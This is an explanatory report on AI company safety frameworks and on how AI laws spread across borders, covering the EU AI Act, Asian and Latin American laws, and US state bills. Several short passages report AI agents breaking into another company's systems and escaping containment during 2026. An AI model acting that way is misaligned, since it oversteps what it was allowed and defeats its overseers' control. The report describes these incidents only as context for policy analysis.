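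An earlier change shows how hard such revisions are to interpret. In October 2024, after finishing one round of full evaluations three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between them from three months to six. A company in a race has reason to test less often. But Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams into hurried, lower-quality tests, which is also plausible. If so, the looser rule led to more careful work.

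After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now considered such promises by AI companies worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if others made no similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise.

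Williams and Freund initially viewed Anthropic's new policy negatively but became more favorable. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow. The old rules also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive measures. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. They worry that if Anthropic reports high risk and carries on regardless, the report will cause much less alarm than a pause would have.

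Independent grades suggest that publishing a framework is a poor guide to how careful a company is. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest overall mark among eight companies, and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and xAI, which had also published frameworks, each got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people. The three companies that wrote frameworks first had the best overall marks, but they may have written them early because they already cared more about safety.

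Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI, at least, has since made its rules stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new requirements for training, including no live internet access for frontier models, and a formal argument that a model is safe before it can advance. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. It adopted them after its own agents broke into another company, an incident that it says prompted many of the changes.

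## How one place's rules come to be followed elsewhere

A company's safety framework binds only that company, which can rewrite it. A law can bind every competitor in a territory, but AI developers compete across borders. A strict rule that has no effect abroad may hold back local companies and protect only local residents. But if the rule spreads, a place that regulates early can change how developers behave in countries that never passed such a law.

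EU rules spread in several ways, and people often call all of them the Brussels effect. Some rules apply directly to companies abroad. The AI Act covers a company based anywhere if people use its system's output in the EU, as Almada points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). A company may also follow the EU rule in all its markets because that is cheaper or simpler, which is the de facto Brussels effect. Another country's legislature may copy the rule, which is the de jure Brussels effect. Governments may also put the rule's content into a treaty, or engineers may put it into a technical standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

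These routes give people different protection. Suppose the EU requires hiring software to keep a record of its decisions. Under direct legal reach, an American supplier must keep records on applicants in Europe but not on those in Brazil. If the supplier sells the same software everywhere, applicants in Brazil benefit too, but the supplier could stop doing so at any time. A Brazilian law would give them a right to this protection, if it were enforced.

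Copied laws sometimes achieve little. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) notes that it had not led to significant litigation even in the EU. Similarity between two laws is also weak evidence of copying, since legislators who face the same problem may write similar rules.

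A company that already meets a strict rule abroad has reason to ask its own government for the same rule, because its domestic competitors would then bear the cost too. The argument is plausible, and there are American examples, but Siegmann and Anderljung know of only one EU measure, an environmental auditing scheme, for which researchers have shown this happening.

### Bradford's five conditions

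Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) sets out five conditions under which companies will follow one place's rule worldwide without a treaty or a threat.

The market must be large enough that companies would rather adjust than leave. The EU had 500 million consumers and an economy of about $17 trillion when she wrote, but its share of a particular company's sales matters more than the market's total size. European rules on recycling cars and removing toxic metals from them affected Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many cars there, but had hardly any effect on American carmakers, which sold almost none.

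Regulatory capacity means having experts who can write workable rules and officials who can punish companies for breaking them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. Europe's capacity is uneven. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98 percent of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The European Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 extra staff for the AI Act.

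The rule must also be stricter than those of other countries, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others. Until the 1980s the United States often set the strictest consumer and environmental rules, and European companies adjusted to them. The AI Act only partly meets this condition. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) cites stricter Chinese rules on algorithms that recommend content online and a Brazilian bill that would give individuals additional rights.

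The rule must also target something that can't move away. Europeans will not move abroad to use a different chatbot, so a company that wants them as customers has to follow European rules. Financial trading moves more easily, and a European tax on it could drive it to another continent. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI suggested that the AI Act might make the company withdraw from Europe, but he dropped the threat within the week.

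The last condition is that companies find it hard or expensive to sell different versions in different places. Bradford explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) that this condition matters most in her theory. The obstacle may be legal, since two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe. It may be technical, if engineers cannot separate one country's data from another's, or economic, if a single production line is much cheaper than two. Some companies could make two versions but don't want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

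### Clean cars and convenient flags

Bradford built on the work of the political scientist David Vogel, who in 1995 described a "California effect", in which trade pushes rules up toward those of a large, strict market. Cars are the standard example. California adopted its own limits on exhaust in the 1960s. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, several other states were preparing to follow by 1967, and carmakers told Congress they needed a single national standard. In 1990 California introduced a low-emission program that other states later adopted. The National Academies call the program an important milestone in the development of today's standards.

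Federal law made this easier. Only California may set stricter emission limits for cars than the federal government, but other states may adopt California's limits instead of the federal ones. Carmakers therefore faced at most two standards, and a state that wanted cleaner cars could copy an existing rule.

German carmakers helped bring stricter emission limits to Europe in the 1980s. They exported many cars to the United States and already knew how to meet its limits, so tighter European limits would give them an advantage over some rivals. This strengthened the German government's support for such limits, which it had first sought because of public concern about acid rain. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) tested whether trade has this effect more generally in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*. They found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with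 strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as did those with more foreign investment in their car industries. This is better evidence than a few selected cases, though a government that hoped to build an export industry might also have tightened its standards in preparation.

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found a much weaker effect. They concluded that California had at best a minor influence on pollution control costs in other American states from 1977 to 1994, even in its immediate neighbors. The results are compatible because total pollution control costs include those of factories. A car has to meet the limits of the place where it is sold, but a factory in Nevada can sell its goods in California however much it pollutes.

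Competition can also weaken rules, because governments may loosen them to attract business. Scholars call this the "Delaware effect", as Williams recalls in *Globalization and the Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2004), after the small state where many American companies choose to register. Shipping companies likewise choose which country's flag their ships fly, and with it much of the law that applies on board. But Bradford notes that businesses have not moved in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules, and *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the idea of a general race to the bottom dispute it. A government may also decide not to tighten a rule because it fears that companies would leave, even if none would, and this effect is harder to measure.

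AI rules can reach developers abroad or push developers to move. A duty on everyone who sells a model in Europe applies wherever the developer trained it. A developer can escape a duty on laboratories in one country by training somewhere else, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected research to leave the EU if the AI Act burdened research itself. Requiring frontier companies to host evaluators, as Amodei wants, would be a duty on laboratories, but a company with thousands of American staff and huge American data centers could not move quickly to escape it.

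### When two versions cost more than one

A company that has decided to stay in Europe must choose between selling its compliant product everywhere and keeping a second version for other markets. It will sell the compliant one everywhere if

extra cost of complying abroad < cost of keeping two versions

The left side includes any sales the company loses because foreign customers like the compliant product less. The right side includes the cost of a second set of engineers, tests and documents, and of meeting other countries' rules separately.

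Suppose a company has already spent €20 million, which it can't recover, on making its hiring software comply with European law. Using the compliant version outside Europe would cost €3 million a year for staff to check the software's decisions and €2 million in lost sales because the checks make it slower, or €5 million in total. Keeping the old version for foreign customers would cost €8 million a year. The company saves €3 million a year by using one version everywhere, so applicants in Brazil get the European checks too. But if its foreign business doubled, complying abroad would cost €10 million while keeping the old version would still cost €8 million, and the company would do better to keep two versions. A rule is therefore more likely to spread if the regulator's market is large compared with the rest of the world.

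The same comparison gives different answers for different AI duties. The costs in this table are also invented.

| Duty | Extra yearly cost of complying abroad | Yearly cost of two versions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities while training it | €1 million | €100 million | Comply everywhere |
| Have people check important decisions | €10 million | €8 million | Comply only in Europe |
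| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | €0.5 million | €0.1 million | Comply only in Europe |

Testing during training is hard to limit to one jurisdiction because a developer usually trains a large model once and offers it worldwide. To give Americans an untested model, it would have to train another one. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". The two versions would have to diverge near the start of development, so the company would pay for nearly everything twice.

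A company can add a notice for European users at a late stage, without changing the rest of its product. It can guess a visitor's country from their internet address and show Europeans an extra line of text. Similarly, after Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's capabilities there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Human checks are expensive to extend because their cost rises with the number of users. Between 15,000 and 35,000 people moderated content for Facebook, according to a 2021 report cited by Siegmann and Anderljung. Moderating for another continent would require many more people, whereas testing a model costs the same however many people use it.

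But a developer can respond to the test results differently in different places. If the tests show that a model can help people make weapons, the developer could block such requests in Europe and answer them elsewhere. It could also launch the model in America while it finishes the European paperwork, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect some companies to enter other markets first. A European testing rule may therefore improve the whole world's knowledge of a model's dangers without making a developer in a race delay its release elsewhere.

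### How far the GDPR spread

In 2019 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, called for a GDPR for AI. The privacy law was an attractive model because it had spread through both companies and legislatures. Apple and Google adopted its standards for all their markets, as Crum notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025). A 2019 Princeton thesis that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users two of the law's main rights, to have their data erased and to take it to another service. California had passed its own privacy law the year before, so some of those sites may have been responding to that law.

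California's privacy law and Brazil's 2020 privacy law both drew on the GDPR. By 2022, six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted similar rules. China's 2021 privacy law gives people comparable protection against companies, but none against the state.

The GDPR met Bradford's conditions unusually well. A few global platforms handled much of the world's personal data, they could not easily separate Europeans' data from everyone else's, and the law required them to design products with privacy in mind from the start. Foreign governments also had a motive that is not among her five conditions, because adopting similar rules helped keep personal data flowing from Europe to their own companies. Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect governments to get a comparable benefit from copying the AI Act.

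Older rules explain part of the GDPR's influence abroad. European data protection rules had begun to spread partly through a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. The EU's 1995 data protection directive drew on that treaty, and many countries copied the directive.

### Predictions for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung applied a refined version of Bradford's conditions to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft banned a few uses of AI, required notices for some others, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the European market. The table gives their predictions of whether companies would apply each type of rule outside Europe.

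| Type of rule in the 2021 draft | Would companies apply it abroad? |
|---|---|
| Duties for medical devices, machinery and toys that use AI | Likely, if the duties are new |
| Duties for software that hires, fires or directs workers | Plausible |
| Duties for remote face recognition and legal software | Perhaps, if customers see the EU rules as the best available |
| Duties for credit scoring, education, policing and other local or government uses | Unlikely, because suppliers mostly serve one region |
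| Duties for general models that others build into high-risk products | Likely for some |
| Notices that a user is dealing with an AI | Likely for some, but weak |
| Bans on social scoring and live face recognition by the police | Unlikely |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Perhaps, if it covers social media feeds |

Companies can show notices only in Europe or everywhere, and either option costs them little. Siegmann and Anderljung thought some companies would show them everywhere if customers came to see a missing notice as dishonest. A ban gives companies less reason to change what they do outside Europe, because they can withdraw the product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

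They also thought other countries would likely copy parts of the act, especially its requirements for high-risk systems. They expected this mainly from countries that trade heavily with the EU, and considered it more likely in China than at the federal level in the United States. They doubted that European rules would change Chinese companies' behavior, because most of those companies sold mainly at home or already had separate foreign products. That reasoning is weaker now that people around the world use Chinese open-weight models.

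The prediction about general models matters most for frontier developers. It depended on the final act covering such models, which it does. Crum explains that anyone who trains a model with more than about 10²⁵ calculations must test it, reduce the risks and track serious incidents. Almada and Radu consider these duties among the parts of the act most likely to spread. Few companies can afford to train such models, smaller firms build their products on top of them, and a separate European version might cost more than complying everywhere. A developer also cannot escape the duties by describing the model's purpose differently, as it sometimes can with a high-risk product.

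### What spreads, and who learns from whom

Almada and Radu think the AI Act may spread and still do harm. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the act mostly on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. That law measures a risk by multiplying how likely a harm is by how severe it would be. This works for a machine that might crush a hand, but it works poorly for many small intrusions that together leave people with little privacy. The act also leaves much of the detail to companies and private standards bodies, whose members may be software experts who know little about rights.

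Other countries don't share the EU's legal limits and could protect rights directly. Almada and Radu fear that those with few AI experts will copy the act anyway, including its gaps, and that people will assume a compliant product respects their rights. The Council of Europe, which has 46 members, was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights that might have filled the gaps, but Almada and Radu argue that the EU used the negotiations to promote its own approach. Their objection is strongest for a country that would otherwise have written a better law, because one that would have had no law may still gain from an incomplete one. Product safety methods also suit some dangers of frontier models, such as an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, better than they suit discrimination or surveillance.

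Crum doubts that the EU will set the world's standard. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. He argues that the AI Act fits this theory because it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later. European standards bodies will write many of them in contact with colleagues abroad, and AI companies will help to draft the codes for general models. Other places would then influence the EU as well as be influenced by it.

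He also argues that AI products are easier to adapt to each country than the platforms that spread the GDPR. People use a social network because their friends do, but a business can replace one AI model with another. This is convincing for applications such as hiring software or a car's driver assistance, but less so for the large models underneath them, which developers train once for everybody. Both theories may therefore be right about different parts of the same act.

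Crum treats the theories as points on a spectrum, but they imply different outcomes. If Bradford is right, companies will apply the EU's strictest duties worldwide, even where governments disagree with them, and other governments will bring their laws closer to the EU's. If regulators mainly learn from one another, they will copy some provisions, leave out others and try ideas of their own, and the EU will revise its act when another country finds something that works better.

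## Who has followed the first AI laws

Most predictions about the AI Act's influence abroad were made before its main duties applied. By December 2026 there is a record to compare them with, but it is short. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses, the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung thought other countries were most likely to copy.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and software that infers emotions at work or in schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, but developers must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbot developers only have to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and the act adds no new duties for most other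 systems.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an AI that escapes control. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the banned practices, and 3 percent for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

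In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its approval on June 16, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on June 29. The amendments took effect on July 27, as the National Law Review reports, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

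| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Chatbot notices and deepfake labels; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people without consent or child abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of older generators |
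| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

A legislature that copied the high-risk rules before December 2026 did so before anyone had to obey them, so its members could not have known whether the rules worked or what they cost.

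### How to recognize a copied law

Two governments may write similar laws because one copied the other, because both copied a third, or because they faced the same problem. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish these explanations.

Timing can rule out copying only for laws that predate the draft act. The Commission published that draft in April 2021, three years before the act became law, so a country that legislated in 2023 could still have borrowed from it.

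Shared wording is better evidence that one law influenced another when the wording is arbitrary. Almost any legislator would think of stricter rules for AI in hospitals than for AI in video games, so two laws that both do this may have been written independently. Coincidence is less likely if both set the same unusual numerical threshold.

Drafters' statements are the most direct evidence of whether a law followed a foreign one, but they can mislead. A government may cite a respected foreign law to make its own look credible, or play down a foreign law's influence to please voters.

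### South Korea's law

South Korea has the best claim to have followed the EU. Its National Assembly merged 19 bills into one act and passed it in December 2024. The act took effect on January 22, 2026. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, calls it the world's second comprehensive AI law.

The act puts special duties on developers and users of "high-impact" AI. They must plan for risks, provide human oversight and explain results, and the act calls for an assessment of how a system might affect people's fundamental rights. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the areas that count as high-impact. Many are also on the EU's high-risk list, including hiring, loans, student assessment, public benefits and police use of biometric data. South Korea's list adds nuclear facilities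 and leaves out border control and the courts, which the EU includes. The act also requires labels on AI-generated material.

The wording of South Korea's AI law suggests that it drew on more than one source. The law defines an AI system as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying levels of autonomy, which closely resembles the EU's definition. But the EU took its definition largely from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies to which South Korea belongs, so the resemblance doesn't show that South Korea followed the EU. The threshold for the most powerful models is a clearer sign of US influence. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), the government's draft decree set it at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶.

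Choi, a Korean law professor, writes that the act's concepts and duties drew on international discussions, including the EU's act. Choi also describes an American influence that favored letting companies govern themselves, and concludes that South Korea chose its own path between the European and American approaches. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also suggests a possible parallel with an American law, Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk systems.

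South Korea's AI law leaves out the strictest parts of the EU's act. It has no list of banned practices, and CEPA, an American think tank, notes that it does not require the heavy inspections before launch that the EU does. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), less than a thousandth of the EU's €35 million.

Even these fines are on hold. The US International Trade Administration reports that the Korean science ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, such as loss of life. Lee explains that businesses had asked for more time, and that South Korea agreed partly because the EU's own timetable had slipped. This is some of the clearest evidence that the EU influenced the Korean law, though here its influence was to delay enforcement.

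### Brazil, Canada, Japan and Vietnam

Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk, bans those with excessive risk, and ties its largest fines to a company's turnover, as the EU does. It also sets duties for general-purpose systems. The commission of jurists that wrote the original text in 2022 had surveyed foreign rules, including the EU's draft, and very likely borrowed from these rules. The jurists also added rights for individuals that the EU's act lacks. CEPA reported that industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the bill left the Senate.

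Canada has come closest to saying that it followed the EU. Its government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, with duties for "high-impact" systems and fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue for the worst offences. In a 2023 guide to the bill, the government said it had designed the key definitions and the risk-based approach to align with international norms, including the EU's AI Act. But the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would put less emphasis on regulation. CEPA's analysis still lists Canada among the countries moving toward the EU's model, which was fair while the bill was before Parliament.

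Japan passed its AI Promotion Act after the EU's act and with full knowledge of it, but borrowed almost nothing from it. Most of the Japanese law took effect on June 4, 2025, according to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026). It requires the government to encourage AI research and use, and to issue guidelines. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law has no fines or risk tiers.

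Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. An earlier draft had a fourth tier for unacceptable risk, as the EU has. The dropped tier suggests that the drafters began with a foreign model and adapted it, but it isn't proof, since other governments had also published tiered schemes by then.

| Country | Status | Shared with the AI Act | Main difference |
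|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026, most fines deferred | List of sensitive uses, rights assessments, labels, extra duties above a computing threshold | No bans, tiny fines |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk tiers | No separate tier for unacceptable risk |
| Japan | In force since June 2025 | Very little | No fines or risk tiers |
| Brazil | Senate approved it in December 2024 | Risk tiers, bans, fines tied to turnover, duties for general-purpose systems | More rights for individuals |
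| Canada | Lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for high-impact systems, fines tied to revenue | No list of banned uses |

Brazil and Canada, which borrowed most, had the most trouble passing their bills. South Korea passed its law easily, perhaps because it had removed most of the provisions that companies would have fought.

Smaller countries have responded to the EU's AI Act in different ways. CEPA says Peru has two AI laws modeled on the EU's but lacks the oversight to make them work. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile's legislature as one that has imitated the act. Norway is adopting the act outright, but it belongs to the EU's single market and routinely adopts much of EU law. Switzerland has rejected the act's approach and is making narrower changes to carry out the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

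### China legislated first

China had binding rules on AI before the EU did. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) summarizes them. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require large platforms to keep their systems transparent and in line with state-defined values. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar material, took effect in January 2023 and require companies to verify users' real names and review content. In August 2023 China added measures for generative AI, which produces text or images. Companies that offer such services to the public must register, carry out safety checks and moderate what their systems produce.

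China's AI rules took effect before the EU's law, but the texts don't support the idea that the EU followed China. The Chinese rules deal with particular technologies one at a time and largely concern what the public may see, whereas the EU wrote one law for many uses and based it on product safety. The Commission had also published its draft before any of these Chinese rules took effect.

The EU's 2021 draft would have required people to disclose deepfakes, but China made labels for AI-generated content compulsory before the EU did. Since September 2025, China has required both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. The EU's rule on machine-readable marks began to apply only in August 2026. Without statements from the drafters, nobody can tell whether either side learned from the other or both reacted to the same fake videos.

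### Companies that cite the act

The most quoted evidence that the EU AI Act is spreading comes from company disclosures. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports a July 2026 analysis in which the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity connected to the news company, examined disclosures by 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cite the act, 47 percent are based outside the EU, and 35 percent of these foreign companies are in the United States.

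Only about 7 percent of the companies in the sample, or roughly 205, cite the act. Thirteen percent say they follow any AI framework, and 53 percent of those name the act. About 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, including about 34 American companies.

Companies in the EU are still much more likely to cite the act than companies elsewhere. The foundation's earlier report on nearly the same sample counts 676 companies in Europe outside Britain. If all of them were in the EU, 16 percent of EU companies would cite the act, compared with 4 percent of companies elsewhere. Some of the 676 are Swiss or Norwegian, so the real gap is wider. The sample also favors big companies, which are more likely than small ones to sell in Europe and to publish policies on AI.

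The analysis measures what companies write. The foundation used a language model to read annual reports, web pages and policies and record only what they stated explicitly. Staff checked at least a tenth of the results, and companies could correct their entries. This is a sensible way to study disclosure, but a company can mention the AI Act in its annual report without changing its software.

The act covers an American company whose hiring software screens applicants in France, as Hajdari explains. Hajdari therefore can't infer from the location of companies' headquarters that nearly half of those citing the act have no legal obligation to follow it, as the same article claims earlier. When a company like the American one cites the act, the most likely reason is that the law applies to it. The Brussels effect, as Bradford defines it, would begin only when the company gave applicants in Brazil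 the same protection.

The article also says that the high-risk duties would bind companies from August 2026, but legislators had by then agreed to postpone them to December 2027. So a company that claimed in 2026 to follow the act's rules on hiring software was describing a plan or a voluntary practice.

The available evidence on company practice is discouraging. Only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Fewer than 3 percent report having a formal register of the AI models they use, and a company without one would find it hard to show that it had assessed them all. Non-European companies that cite the act do better than European ones on strategy and board oversight, but the act may have had little to do with this, because a non-European company that cites a European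 law must already be unusually attentive to AI policy.

A better test is a duty whose results anyone can check, such as the act's rule on training summaries, which are posted on public websites and available in every country. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that its researchers had found about two thirds of the summaries they expected. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that the Commission's AI Office wrote later that month to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary, demanding one and an account of how they comply with copyright law. People outside Europe will benefit from whatever those companies publish, though a summary may reveal little and doesn't require a company to change how it trains a model.

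### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For frontier developers, the main document is a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, assess each of their most advanced models against it and report serious incidents.

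OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Soares (2026), in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, reports that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter and that Meta refused to sign. Meta had said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the original list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show their compliance in some other way.

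When developers sell a model worldwide, their promises about testing it should benefit people everywhere, but it is hard to tell what the code added. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks more than a year before the code existed, so it partly turned their own practice into an obligation. That still has some value, because a developer that weakened its safeguards too far would now have to answer to a regulator.

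How much that matters depends on enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and turn to its formal powers if those fail. These powers let it demand access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and order the model off the European market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about that year's incidents, including how they had changed their security since. If its questions lead either company to contain its test agents better, companies far from Europe will be safer too. OpenAI had tightened its rules before the Commission asked, so the Commission could not claim credit for those changes.

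### Products that Europeans got late

A company can also respond to a strict rule by keeping its product out of the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organization GovAI, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for Britain. Meta had the highest share in the EU, at about 26 percent of its releases.

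GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and omissions mainly to regulation. The usual reason was data protection law, especially doubts about training on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Britain has similar data protection laws, but people in the EU waited more often, probably because EU regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

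These delays count against a simple version of the Brussels effect. If Meta had found it cheaper to follow European privacy rules everywhere, it would have launched everywhere at once. Instead it treated Europe as a separate market, at least for a time. But the pattern has weakened. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from Europe.

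### California, New York and Congress

American states have copied one another more clearly than any country has copied the EU. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness from developers and better reporting of incidents. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which largely follows those recommendations and took effect in January 2026.

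SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it does not set a standard for how safe a model must be.

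New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The original text was tougher than SB 53, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The new version cuts the maximum fine to $3 million, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

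All the evidence here points to California's influence on New York. The changes came after California had acted, they moved New York's text toward California's, and Hochul said that the law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a unified benchmark. Companies that already had to comply in California wanted the same rules in New York, as Bradford's theory predicts. But New York also accepted weaker rules than its own legislature had chosen, so California's law limited New York's as well as encouraging it.

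It is less clear that either state followed Europe. The threshold is the one in Biden's order, and the central duty is to publish a safety framework, which the leading companies had been doing since 2023. The EU and California may have written the same industry practice into law at about the same time. California asks for more openness in one respect, because SB 53 has developers publish their frameworks, while the European code has them send their full frameworks to the AI Office. Colorado's 2024 law looks more European because it deals with high-risk decisions in fields such as employment and housing, but the state postponed it before it could take effect.

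Opponents of state rules have kept trying to override them. The moratorium failed in the Senate. Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not repeal any state law by itself, but it ordered court challenges and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome laws. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have replaced some state laws, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety groups objected.

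Three other proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model, and all would leave stricter state laws in place. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast models improve.

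Little in these proposals resembles European law. Schiff's bill would go further than the EU, which lets a developer release a general-purpose model without permission and steps in afterward if something is wrong. Amodei had been promoting the idea of placing evaluators inside companies. The timing suggests that the agents' escapes over the summer influenced the proposals more than anything the EU did. In August, soon after the companies disclosed those incidents, Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) noted a report that even the White House might consider an independent regulator. Uuk reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centers, which improves the proposals' chances.

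### Whether the effect is weak or reviving

CEPA and Brookings both argue, for different reasons, that the act will change little outside Europe. CEPA looks at governments and blames the act's complexity, which combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even European lawyers find hard to follow. It also thinks many governments see more benefit than danger in AI and are put off by the costs of compliance before launch. The record mostly supports CEPA, because even South Korea, the best example of a follower, removed the expensive parts.

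Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the act was still a proposal, predicted that manufacturers would build one version of a medical device or robot arm for all markets, because a second production line is expensive. For software, it predicted that whether firms followed the act outside Europe would depend on how connected their users were. LinkedIn matches employers with candidates across borders, so it would find it hard to apply European rules to only some members' recommendations. A firm that builds a separate hiring tool for each client could easily follow the act only in Europe. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because the high-risk duties they concern will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

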